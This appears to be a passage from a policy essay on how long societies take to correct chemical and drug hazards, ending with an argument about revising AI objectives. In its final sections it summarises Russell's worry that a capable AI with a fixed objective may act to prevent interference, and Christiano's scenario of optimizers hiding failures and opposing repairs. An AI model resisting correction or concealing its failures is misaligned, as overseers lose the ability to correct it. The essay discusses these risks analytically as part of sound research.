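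The peak in papers about a chemical also doesn't reliably show when it was regulated. The two happened to coincide for DDT, but papers on trichloroacetic acid, a by-product of chlorinating drinking water, peaked in 2009, more than a decade after the first American limit. Papers on the solvent 1,4-dioxane peaked the same year, but the solvent still had no federal drinking-water limit when Halden wrote. For the carcinogen NDMA, he found no apparent connection between publishing and regulation.

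The 14 years are therefore best read as the time scientific attention takes to build once it starts. Halden calls his contaminants a convenience sample, and he chose ones that had already received a lot of attention. He looked only at American rules and did not adjust his counts for the growth of science as a whole.

### Two years at best, 22 at worst

In *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022), the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, timed the procedures under the European Union's two main chemical laws. It examined 1,109 chemical dossiers that had gone through these procedures since 2007 or were still pending. It worked out the shortest, median and longest time for each step, then added these up across the steps. The table gives the times for a restriction, which limits particular uses of a chemical.

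| | Assessing the need for a rule | Restriction procedure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1 month | 28 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Median | 20 months | 67 months | 7 years 3 months |
| Longest | 131 months | 137 months | 22 years 4 months |

The last row adds the slowest assessment to the slowest restriction, whether or not they concerned the same chemical. The first row likewise combines the quickest example of each step. No chemical can have spent 22 years in these procedures, because the main law had been in force for only 15. Yet the writer Shachi Mokashi repeats the two extremes as the best and slowest cases.

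Summaries also differ on the typical time. The Bureau's own headline is "a decade", whereas the Food Packaging Forum reports about twenty years. The longer figure includes 12 years for checking a company's data and evaluating the substance. Santos and colleagues assumed those 12 years because officials do not record how long the two steps take, and they acknowledge that the steps usually overlap.

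The 67-month median is better supported, and it is close to the five years that the European Court of Auditors found for a single PFAS. Preparing a proposal takes 12 months, and the European Chemicals Agency then needs 18 to deliver its scientific opinion. The European Commission takes 19 months to decide, and the rule takes effect 18 months later. More than half of the time comes after the scientific opinion. The European Ombudsman found a similar delay on the separate route by which companies apply to keep using a dangerous substance, where the Commission took an average of 14.5 months to prepare draft decisions that the law requires within three months.

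The Bureau campaigns for faster bans, but at least one of its assumptions shortened the delays it reported. Santos and colleagues gave every pending decision an imaginary date of 1 March 2022. They also measured delays only from when officials took up a chemical, which leaves out the years before anybody recognized the harm.

In 2022 the Commission published a plan to restrict 22 groups of chemicals. Four years later it had not started on seven of the groups and had "effectively frozen" seven more, according to a check by the Bureau and the legal charity ClientEarth reported in e-mc2.gr's *Largest-ever ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by ‘extremely frustrating’ delays*.

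### Two volumes of case histories

The European Environment Agency followed its 2001 collection of 14 hazards with a second volume in 2013. The new volume adds cases ranging from mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan to insecticides that harm honeybees, and covers newer technologies whose risks were still uncertain. The agency chose the topics with its editors, scientific advisers and an academy of occupational health experts. It then invited specialists to write the chapters and sent them seven questions to answer. Other experts reviewed the chapters.

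edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight, so the histories are a good source for what officials knew in a given year. They are unreliable for averages because the cases are not a random sample, and the agency says most involve warnings that nobody acted on. Many contributors had also taken part in the disputes they described. Needleman, for example, co-wrote the chapter on lead.

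A critic writing for Cambridge Network calls the second volume "highly political", and its preface does attack inequality and short-term politics. That is a reason to check its recommendations carefully, but it doesn't make the dates wrong. The volume also contains some successes. PreventionWeb notes that five of its stories illustrate the benefits of responding quickly to a warning. (A later section takes up the agency's search for false alarms.)

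### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Leaded gasoline and asbestos are famous largely because correction came so late. Suppose a country discovers 100 hazards and corrects 90 of them in 3 years each and the other ten in 40 years each. The average delay is 6.7 years. Historians will mostly write about those ten, because they did the most damage, so a reader who averages the delays in their books will get a figure close to 40.

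An opposite bias makes delays look shorter than they are. Hazards that nobody has yet recognized have no dates, so they appear in no table, and cases still under way will end up with longer delays than they have now. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

A fairer sample would come from a list of hazards compiled without regard to how long correction took. Lists of withdrawn medicines come fairly close. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) searched official databases, reference books and journals for drugs that companies or regulators had taken off the market between 1950 and 2014.

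| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(Medians do not add up the way averages do, so the first two rows need not sum to the third.)

Six years from report to withdrawal is about a fifth of the median time from warning to first rule in the industrial cases, even though a withdrawal usually does far more than a first rule. Drug regulators moved faster partly because they acted on weaker evidence. In 71 percent of withdrawals, the best evidence available was reports of individual patients. British officials had received such reports about asbestos workers by 1906 but waited for a survey. Drug regulators could also act by canceling the license that a drug needs.

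The sample leaves out harmful drugs that have never been withdrawn, and it measures the time only until the first country acted. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The longest gap in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, which covers 95 medicines linked to deaths, is 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital in Sweden.

### Thalidomide

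The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In mid-November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company that the drug was probably causing severe limb defects in babies. A newspaper printed the story on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug at about the same time, less than two weeks after Lenz's warning. British sales stopped within about another week.

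The length of the delay again depends on which warning counts as the first. Around 1959, doctors began reporting nerve damage in adults who took thalidomide, and in 1960 German pediatricians described unusual limb defects, before anyone knew the cause. The correction took about two years from the first reports of nerve damage. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration used those reports to hold up approval, so the drug never went on general sale there. Elsewhere it injured more than 10,000 children, and it stayed on sale in some countries well into 1962.

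Thalidomide differed from the slower cases in several ways. The limb defects had been extremely rare, anyone could see them at birth, and they appeared within nine months of the dose. Mothers could often name the pill they had taken. Other sedatives were on sale, and the doctors who noticed the pattern did not work for the company.

### What predicts a long delay

Those features suggest four possible predictors: latency, visibility, substitutes and independent measurement. The table ranks the cases by recognition delay.

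| Case | Recognition (years) | Latency | Visible in one person or animal | Substitute at the time | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 57 | Months to years | No | Yes | From 1965 |
| PFOA | 42 | Years | No | For some uses | From 2005 |
| PCBs | 34 | Years | Only at high doses | For some uses | From 1966 |
| Asbestosis | 32 | 7 to 25 years | Yes, but late | For some uses | From 1928 |
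| Cigarettes | 25 | Decades | Disease yes, cause no | Few that smokers wanted | From 1950 |
| DDT | 24 | Up to a few years | Deaths yes, thin shells no | For many uses | Eggshells from 1967 |
| CFCs | 14 | Years | No | For spray cans | From 1957 |
| Thalidomide | About 2 | Under nine months | Yes | Yes | By doctors, from the start |

Eight cases cannot separate four overlapping causes statistically, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

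The time a harm takes to appear is a poor predictor of how long recognition took. Lead had the longest recognition delay even though it affects a child's brain within a few years, while smoking had the fifth longest even though lung cancer takes decades to appear. A long latency delays the first warning more than it prolongs the dispute that follows. Factories were mass-producing cigarettes by the 1880s, for example, but the first credible warning came in 1939.

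People seem to recognize visible harm sooner. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that the first account of heart damage came a median of 5.5 years after a drug's launch, compared with 15 years for drug abuse, which is easier to miss or blame on the patient. But people can recognize a harm and still do nothing. In Minamata, residents who ate fish from the bay suffered severe and sometimes fatal poisoning. Doctors officially identified the disease in 1956 and traced it to a chemical factory's waste, according to the European Environment Agency. The factory kept using the process responsible until 1968.

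Substitutes help explain which uses end first, but they rarely start a correction. GM had ethanol available as a substitute for lead in 1921. The Independent reports that when British filling stations introduced unleaded gasoline, almost nobody bought it, although it cost no more than leaded. Even after a tax cut made it about 5 pence a gallon cheaper, only one motorist in a hundred used it. The length of a phase-out seems to depend as much on how long existing equipment lasts as on substitutes. Farmers use up a supply of DDT in a season or two, whereas a transformer filled with PCBs can run for decades.

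The timing of independent measurement fits the recognition delays best. In the two slowest cases, the manufacturers held nearly all the evidence for decades. Once outsiders measured the harm or the contamination, specialists usually agreed fairly soon. Agreement took about two years for asbestosis and for thin eggshells, three for the ozone hole, four for PCBs, seven for PFOA and 14 each for lead and smoking. The median delay was four years from independent measurement, compared with 28.5 years from the first warning.

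This is partly circular, because the measurements convinced people, and growing concern also attracts money for measurement. Smoking is another reason not to rely on this factor alone, since independent studies were plentiful in the 1950s and the argument still lasted until 1964. But Halden's contaminants suggest that the ability to measure often comes first. Concern about perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient, grew quickly after new methods around 2000 could detect it at a few parts per billion instead of hundreds. Triclocarban, an ingredient of antibacterial soap, went almost unnoticed in the environment for nearly half a century, until chemists published a simple test for it in 2004.

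## Which harms could be undone and which could not

A ban stops new releases of a substance but doesn't remove what is already in the air, the soil or people's bodies. The damage may also outlast the substance, so recovery time depends on both how fast the substance disappears and whether the thing it damaged can repair itself. Asia's vultures breed slowly and will take far longer to recover than diclofenac takes to break down. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the ozone layer can rebuild itself, but only as fast as the chlorine from CFCs clears.

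### A simple model of what builds up

Let S be the amount of a substance present, E the amount released each year and k the share of S that disappears per year. Then S changes by E − kS a year. While S is small, losses are smaller than releases, so the stock grows. It levels off at S = E/k, where losses equal releases. If releases stop, a fraction e^(−kt) of the stock is left after t years. A tonne stays for 1/k years on average, which atmospheric chemists call the lifetime. About 63 percent of the stock is gone one lifetime after releases stop.

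NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* gives lifetimes of 5 years for methyl chloroform, a solvent that the ozone treaty also controls, and 102 years for CFC-12. The European food-safety opinion *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluorooctane sulfonic acid* found no indication that the fluorinated part of PFOS breaks down in the environment, so its k is close to zero. Suppose factories release 1,000 tonnes of each substance a year for 50 years and then stop.

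| Tonnes present | Methyl chloroform | CFC-12 | PFOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 906 | 995 | 1,000 |
| After 50 years, when releases stop | 5,000 | 39,500 | 50,000 |
| 25 years after the stop | 34 | 30,900 | 50,000 |
| 100 years after the stop | Almost none | 14,800 | 50,000 |
| Level at which the stock would settle | 5,000 | 102,000 | Never settles |

After one year the three amounts are nearly the same, so a regulator who measured only the amount present would see little difference between a problem that will clear up in a couple of decades and one that will not clear up at all.

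Between 1993 and 2020, measured methyl chloroform in the air fell by 99 percent, about what the formula gives if releases had stopped in 1993. CFC-12 fell by only 2.8 percent, compared with the formula's 23 percent, because releases continued. Poorer countries could legally make CFCs until 2010, and old equipment and foam kept leaking.

The formula treats the whole world as one container. *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) uses a fuller model with separate compartments for air, surface ocean and soil. It compares hypothetical chemicals with half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. At the same steady rate of release, levels of the short-lived chemicals stabilised within 20 days, while levels of the long-lived ones took 33 to 48.5 years. In another scenario, releases grew for ten years and then shrank for ten. Levels of the short-lived chemical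 fell as releases fell, but the long-lived one kept building up for four and a half years after releases peaked. A government that starts cutting emissions of such a chemical may see the pollution get worse for years.

### Four kinds of harm

The harms in the historical cases fall into four groups, and most of the substances appear in more than one.

| Case | Fades within about 20 years | Takes generations | Permanent for the people harmed | Lost for good |
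|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Lead in air and blood | Lead in city soil | Lower IQ | – |
| Asbestos | Dust in factory air | Asbestos left in buildings | Scarred lungs, cancers | – |
| CFCs | – | Ozone layer | Fatal skin cancers | – |
| DDT | – | Birds of prey, residues in soil | Unclear | The original eastern peregrines |
| PCBs | Levels in short-lived animals | Levels in killer whales | Learning problems after exposure in the womb | Whale populations, if they collapse |
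| PFAS | PFOS and PFOA in blood | – | Some cancers, probably | Clean rain, soil and sea |
| Cigarettes | Part of the extra cancer risk | – | Lung cancers | – |
| Feeds and chatbots | The software's behavior | Unknown | Unknown | – |

Correction after the fact suits harms that fade, but even then, ending the cause may not be enough. After Gauthier and colleagues switched off X's feed algorithm, for example, users still followed the accounts it had led them to follow.

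The slow recoveries, such as that of the ozone layer (2040 to 2066 by WMO's dates), need patience and continued compliance.

Removing a harmful substance does not heal the permanent injuries it has caused. *The Effect of Chelation on Blood Pressure in Lead-Exposed Children* summarizes the best evidence, a trial of 780 American children aged one or two with moderately high blood lead (20 to 44 micrograms per deciliter). Doctors gave about half of them succimer, a drug that binds lead so that the body excretes it, and gave the others a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead for several months but made no difference to the children's IQ or behavior scores three and five years after treatment began.

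Stangle, Smith and colleagues (2006), in *Succimer Chelation Improves Learning, Attention, and Arousal Regulation in Lead-Exposed Rats*, found that succimer helped rats exposed to lead early in life but caused lasting impairment in rats that had never been exposed. Washam (2007), in *Another Look at Succimer*, presented the result as a sign that the deficits might be reversible. Treatment may work if it is early or thorough enough, and the children's trial can't rule that out. But that trial is better evidence about children than a rat experiment is, and no treatment has restored any of the estimated 824 million IQ points that Americans lost to lead.

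A permanent injury ends with the person who suffers it, and children born after the correction can escape it, but some losses affect everyone who comes later. The European Environment Agency counts species loss and persistent chemical contamination among these. None of the substances in the table is known to have wiped out an entire species, but the peregrines that once bred in the eastern United States did die out, and the captive-bred birds that replaced them came from mixed stock.

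PFAS are the clearest case of lasting contamination. Scientists used to expect that long-chain PFAS would wash into the oceans and stay there. *Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (Cousins, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that sea spray carries them back to land, and concludes that the levels in rain are practically irreversible. Even on the Tibetan Plateau, the cleanest place it reviewed for PFOA, rain contained about 14 times the EPA's 2022 advisory level, though only about a seventieth of the enforceable limit the EPA set in 2024. It is debatable whether rain with these levels is dangerous, but nobody has a way to clean it.

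"Practically irreversible" may also be too strong for some wildlife. *Half a Century of Per‐ and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in Northern Gannet Eggs* estimates that PFOS in the eggs halves every 54 years, or every 21 years after a further correction for the birds' place in the food chain. These estimates are uncertain because some emissions continue, and a decline in the eggs does not show that the chemical is breaking down.

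### Clean-up that is possible but unaffordable

Destroying a persistent chemical is fairly cheap while it is still concentrated. Cousins and Ng's team put the cost of destroying CFCs drained from equipment at about $4 to $6 per kilogram. Very hot incinerators can also destroy PCBs and PFAS.

Once PFOS has spread, the expensive part of cleanup is collecting it. One worldwide survey found a median of 0.47 micrograms of PFOS per kilogram in soils with no known source of PFAS nearby. Recovering one kilogram of PFOS from soil at that concentration would require treating about 2.1 million tonnes of soil, which would cost more than $200 million if treatment cost $100 a tonne.

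Governments clean up the worst places and leave the rest. The US Air Force alone expected to spend $2 billion on water contaminated with PFAS, and Europe's highest cost estimate reaches €1.7 trillion in large part because of thorough clean-up. The cost of old PCB contamination in the European Union may have reached €75 billion between 1971 and 2018. Short-chain PFAS are even harder to clean up because they are too mobile to concentrate for treatment.

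Sometimes the authorities change the standard instead. In 2018 the Dutch government set a limit of 0.1 micrograms of PFOS or PFOA per kilogram of soil that builders dig up or dredge. Ordinary soil often exceeded the limit, and 70 percent of building projects that involved moving soil stopped. After builders protested, the government relaxed the limit. The change was probably sensible, since the old rule stopped construction without removing any of the chemicals, but it also meant accepting the contamination.

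### Persistence as a reason to act early

Regulators usually ask whether a chemical is toxic before they restrict it. In 2019, Cousins and colleagues proposed that high persistence alone should be enough to justify restriction, which they call the "P-sufficient approach". They suggest a half-life of more than six months as a rough guide to what counts as high, and leave the exact cutoff to regulators.

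They argue that a chemical can do harm in an unlimited number of ways, so no set of tests can rule all of them out. If a chemical turns out to have an unexpected effect, a ban ends the exposure quickly when the chemical is short-lived, but exposure to a persistent one continues for decades or longer. They share the concern, raised in the Madrid Statement, that concentrations will keep rising to untested levels. For these chemicals, they would treat persistence as a proxy for harms that nobody has found yet.

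The history of known hazards supports the claim that tests miss some harms. Researchers often link a hazard to one harm and later find others, a pattern the European Environment Agency calls "harm expansion". They linked smoking first to lung cancer, then to other cancers, heart disease and damage to the fetus. They linked everyday lead exposure first to lower IQ in children and later to heart disease in adults. West Virginia's drinking-water guideline for PFOA was once 150,000 parts per trillion, which is 37,500 times the national limit set in 2024.

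Under the proposal, regulators would first phase out uses of persistent chemicals that serve convenience or sales. For uses that health or safety requires and that have no workable alternative, they would require measures such as collection and recycling to keep the chemicals from escaping. When Cousins's team wrote, European law required companies to minimize emissions of a very persistent chemical only if it also built up strongly in living things, or was both toxic and prone to build up.

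ChemSec's *Explained* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for safer chemicals, addresses the objection that many persistent materials, such as sand, glass and concrete, are harmless. It replies that living things do not generally absorb sand, and that the argument concerns substances that people invented. Cousins and Ng's team also leave out minerals and metals.

Limiting the rule to synthetic chemicals answers the objection about sand, but it would have excluded asbestos, a natural mineral, and lead, an element, which are two of the worst hazards on record. The rule would also have excluded thalidomide and diclofenac, because they do not last. It would have covered DDT, PCBs, PFAS and CFCs, and it would have applied to CFCs decades before anyone suspected an effect on ozone.

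The objection is harder to answer for synthetic chemicals that last and seem fairly safe, such as trifluoroacetic acid, a very small PFAS that is accumulating in the environment. Cousins's team accept that its known toxicity is low but would flag it anyway. The European Union is now evaluating whether it harms reproduction. The team also argue that so many persistent chemicals have caused serious damage that others very likely will. This inference is weaker than it looks, because researchers study the chemicals that cause harm, and the team do not count the persistent ones that have caused none. Durability also often makes a product useful, as with pigments in paint.

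The better argument for the rule is the asymmetry between the two possible mistakes. If a restriction turns out to be unnecessary, the government can lift it, and society has lost some years of benefits. If a missing restriction turns out to have been necessary, the government can't recall the chemical. (A later section looks at what unnecessary restrictions cost.)

### What a late correction leaves behind

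The stock model also shows the effect of delay. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a government could have stopped releases after 40 years but waited until year 50. Factories release an extra 10,000 tonnes of each substance in those ten years. By year 75, about 29 tonnes of the extra methyl chloroform remain, along with 7,500 tonnes of the extra CFC-12 and all 10,000 tonnes of the extra PFOS. The delay prolongs the problem by ten years for methyl chloroform, which is short-lived, but makes it permanently larger for PFOS.

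Much of the damage may also come after the correction. If each tonne of CFC-12 does the same harm every year it stays in the air, 79 percent of the harm from the 50 years of releases occurs after the releases stop. For methyl chloroform, the share is 10 percent. The harm from PFOS has no final total because it continues as long as the chemical remains.

Stopping late is still worthwhile. If the factories had kept going, there would be 75,000 tonnes of PFOS in year 75 instead of 50,000. But revising an objective to ban a substance changes only E. The accumulated stock shrinks only at the rate k, unless somebody can afford to remove it.

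## What the delays imply for revising AI objectives

A thirty-year delay does more damage when a harmful practice spreads quickly than when it spreads slowly. If AI changes the world faster than chemicals and cigarettes did, the same delays would cost more. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every objective that designers give an AI system will leave out something people care about.
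2. People notice late that an omitted value is suffering, and act later still.
3. The damage before a correction grows with the speed of change multiplied by the delay.
4. AI raises the speed at which the pursuit of an objective changes the world.
5. So if the damage is not to grow, corrections must come sooner or something must limit the speed.

Stuart Russell defends the first premise in *If We Succeed* (2022). Engineers usually fix an objective and leave the machine to find the best way of reaching it. He writes that they have "very little chance" of specifying that objective completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a board game. He compares designers to people who get three wishes from a genie and always need the third to undo the first two. Revising an objective is like using the third wish, which Russell doubts would always be available, because a capable machine with a fixed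 objective may act in advance to prevent interference. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a badly incomplete objective would survive long enough to do great harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system important work only after it has done well at minor work, so a system without common sense would fail early. Starting with minor work exposes faults that show up quickly, but a similar trial would not have caught the harm from leaded gasoline, which a committee of medical experts cleared after seven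 months of study.

The conclusion also leaves out benefits, which a faster system delivers sooner. People may reasonably accept some extra harm to get those benefits sooner, as they did when they used DDT to stop typhus in Naples. That choice is easier to defend when the harm is temporary.

### Speed multiplied by delay

Suppose an omitted value starts at 100 units and pursuing a proxy objective removes 1 unit a year. In the industrial cases, the median time from the first warning to the first binding rule was 30.5 years, so the value would lose 30.5 units before a rule arrived. If the loss were ten times as fast, nothing would be left after ten years. Limiting the loss to 30.5 units would then require a correction within about three years, or within about 16 weeks if the loss were a hundred times as fast.

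| Delay before correction | Loss at 1 unit a year | At 10 units a year | At 100 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 years, the industrial median | 30.5 | All 100 | All 100 |
| 6 years, the median for withdrawn drugs | 6 | 60 | All 100 |
| 5 days, as with the GPT-4o update | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The tenfold speed is only an illustration, but it can be compared with a calculation by Russell. World output per person rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, a period that includes the start of every industrial case from asbestos to PFAS. Russell calculates what it would be worth if general-purpose AI raised world output tenfold again over ten or twenty years, roughly 10 to 19 times as fast. He offers this as a measure of what is at stake rather than a forecast, and output is a poor guide to how quickly any particular omitted value declines.

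The table probably understates the loss. It starts counting at the first warning, when some damage has usually happened already, and stops at the first rule, although the British asbestos rules of 1931 did not end the harm. But it also leaves out recovery, which would reduce the loss. If the value recovers each year by a tenth of what it has lost, damage of 1 unit a year levels off at a total loss of 10 units, however long the delay. Damage of 10 units a year levels off at 100 units, which is the entire value.

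The rate of loss may also keep rising. If it starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year, the total loss after t years is (2^t − 1) / ln 2, or about 1.44 × (2^t − 1).

| Years | Total loss at a steady speed | Total loss if the speed doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 44.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 90.9 |

After three years, nine-tenths of the value would remain, and an official reviewing the situation might well ask for more research. After six years, only a tenth would remain. To keep the loss to 30.5 units, the correction must come within four and a half years if the speed doubles every year, or within about 12 years if it doubles every five years.

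Starting cautiously, at a tenth of the initial speed, makes the value last only 3.3 years longer if the speed still doubles every year. A fixed schedule of reviews also becomes inadequate, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition limits the speed multiplied by the interval between reviews. If a yearly review is just enough today, reviews would have to come every 11 days after five doublings.

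Nearly all of these inputs are unknown. Nobody has measured how quickly AI is lowering most of the values it might affect, and some of those values have no agreed unit. The speed could rise steadily, exponentially or in bursts. Nobody knows how far a value can fall before the loss becomes serious. The delay is just as uncertain for AI, since one chatbot fault took five days to correct and the dispute over engagement-ranked feeds has lasted nine years. The formulas can show which inputs matter most, but they cannot give a deadline for acting.

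### Frequent reviews of the wrong thing

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the whole state of the world at every review, including the attributes that the proxy omits. This assumption failed repeatedly in the industrial cases. Kehoe measured lead for decades but missed its effects on children's learning, and NASA's software marked the low ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors.

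The delay in the second premise is therefore longer than the interval between reviews, because it includes the time until somebody measures the right thing. More frequent reviews do not shorten that time. In the industrial cases, specialists usually accepted that the harm was real within a few years of the first independent measurements. An AI developer could revise an objective every day and still take years to notice the decline of something it never measured. The mathematical guarantee of improvement does not apply to such a value, however short the interval between reviews.

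### Whether AI would make the delay longer

The arithmetic so far assumes that speed and delay are independent. Several writers expect AI to affect both, because it could make harm harder to notice and weaken the people who would correct it.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works well for goals people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime. It works badly for goals such as actually preventing crime, which require people to understand what they are doing. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try huge numbers of strategies. A police force that relied on it might eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safer by hiding its own failures.

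Christiano expects people to manage these problems "for a while" by recognizing them, improving the proxies and adding restrictions. Eventually, he thinks, the systems will become too complex for people to correct by reasoning alone, so correction will need its own trial and error, which will again pursue something easy to measure. At that stage, he expects "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" to oppose large-scale repairs.

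He also doubts there would be a clear moment when people agreed that something had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether the world was improving. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. If he is right, the recognition delay might never end, so the decision delay would never properly begin.

In the comments on the post, Christiano (2019) added that the period in which people could still change course might seem "pretty brief" to an onlooker. The researcher Carl Shulman thought a long middle stage was unlikely for a different reason. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as Facebook's click-maximizing. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose almost all control.

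Their disagreement is partly about whether people who can correct a harm will do so. Facebook's record gives Shulman only limited support, since the company took three years to make a fix that its engineers could have made overnight, and better tools would not have removed its interest in engagement.

Russell thinks people have already lost to a machine with a fixed objective, one made of human components instead of computers. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he says in an NZ Herald article. People gave the industry the objective of maximizing profit, "and it has won". In his view, it has outwitted the rest of humanity.

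The comparison fits leaded gasoline and tobacco well, because companies funded much of the research on their own products and fought restrictions. It fits CFCs less well, because DuPont agreed to stop production less than two weeks after an international panel reported wider ozone losses. The comparison also leaves out an important difference, which is that a corporation needs employees, who can refuse orders or leak documents. The public began to learn what tobacco companies knew because whistleblowers leaked internal papers.

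*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need for people is a large part of what keeps societies working in people's interests. People steer governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Governments and companies also need people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers, so they have reasons to keep them healthy and educated. If AI took over most of this work, both kinds of influence would weaken. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

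States funded mainly by oil revenue are their main precedent. These states depend less on taxpayers and often respond to them less, although Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

Efforts to correct industrial harms relied heavily on the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. American consumers cut back on spray cans before the government banned CFC propellants, and Selikoff traced asbestos disease through a workers' union. If people lose this influence, corrections will take longer while harm accumulates faster, and the damage will grow faster than it would from either change alone.

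Kulveit and colleagues also expect rules to lag behind. Employers must meet safety standards and pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers, but AI systems carry few equivalent costs, which gives companies another reason to replace staff. People also need time to learn to handle new dangers, as they did with spam, online radicalization and addictive feeds, and AI could produce subtler versions of these faster than a society learns to resist them. The pressures also reinforce one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes.

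Their argument is weakest where it depends on AI replacing most human work. By their own figures, labor's share of American output has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, through many waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. A long pause in that progress would give institutions time to adapt.

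### How fast AI changes the world

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with the fourth premise. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and the spread of those products through an economy. They think most benefits and risks come from use, so even a sudden advance in the laboratory need not change the world quickly.

For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains from electricity hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work before electric motors made much difference. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

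In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. When they reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as estimates of criminal risk, they found mostly decades-old statistical methods. A tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the doctor's own diagnosis.

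For a similar reason, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. AlphaZero could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. A car has to learn on real roads, and its developers can expand each round of testing only as far as safety allows.

Slow adoption of AI would help less than it seems to. Leaded gasoline took about a decade to reach 70 percent of the American market, and asbestos use grew for a century, yet both spread much faster than people corrected the harms. If AI spreads no faster than electricity did, the fourth premise fails, but regulatory delays as long as those of the twentieth century could still allow a great deal of damage.

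Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if adoption never speeds up, citing social media as an example. When a vehicle fails, investigators can often trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how social media feeds affect people, so companies have felt less pressure to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble vehicles and others to resemble social media.

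Since their essay appeared, AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2 percent of it. Later models have solved far more. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic also rose steeply in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that tests like FrontierMath measure methods better than they measure usefulness, so that result does not refute them. The revenue is harder to reconcile with their view, because customers are paying to use the products. The evidence from software is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems but had only a modest measurable effect on real software engineering. Coding systems have improved a great deal since then, so that judgment may no longer hold.

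AI's abilities are improving very quickly, but their effects may arrive more slowly. Calculating what regulatory delays imply for AI requires knowing how fast those effects arrive, and no one has a reliable general estimate. Errors in forecasting AI's abilities still matter for planning a correction, because a government that schedules its review for the year when experts expect a new ability will start late if the ability arrives early.

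People also disagree about whether companies would slow down to leave time for corrections. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes governments are failing to keep pace and have left companies in a dangerous race. He called letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" a "total dereliction of duty".

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that companies have often competed by neglecting safety and that governments know how to stop this. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all did it until regulation made them bear more of the cost. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and became the most successful, while Cruise lost its license and Uber sold its self-driving unit. These examples are encouraging for harms that people can trace to one company, but less so for gradual harms that many companies cause together, such as the damage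 that leaded exhaust did to children's learning.

### Preparing for harms nobody predicted

Besides limiting the speed and shortening the delay, a society can reduce the damage by becoming more resilient, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Resilience means preparing to absorb a shock and keep working, so that less is lost for a given speed and delay.

Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including stronger defenses against cyberattacks, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. Others involve a trade-off. Making powerful models widely available would help more people defend themselves and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control.

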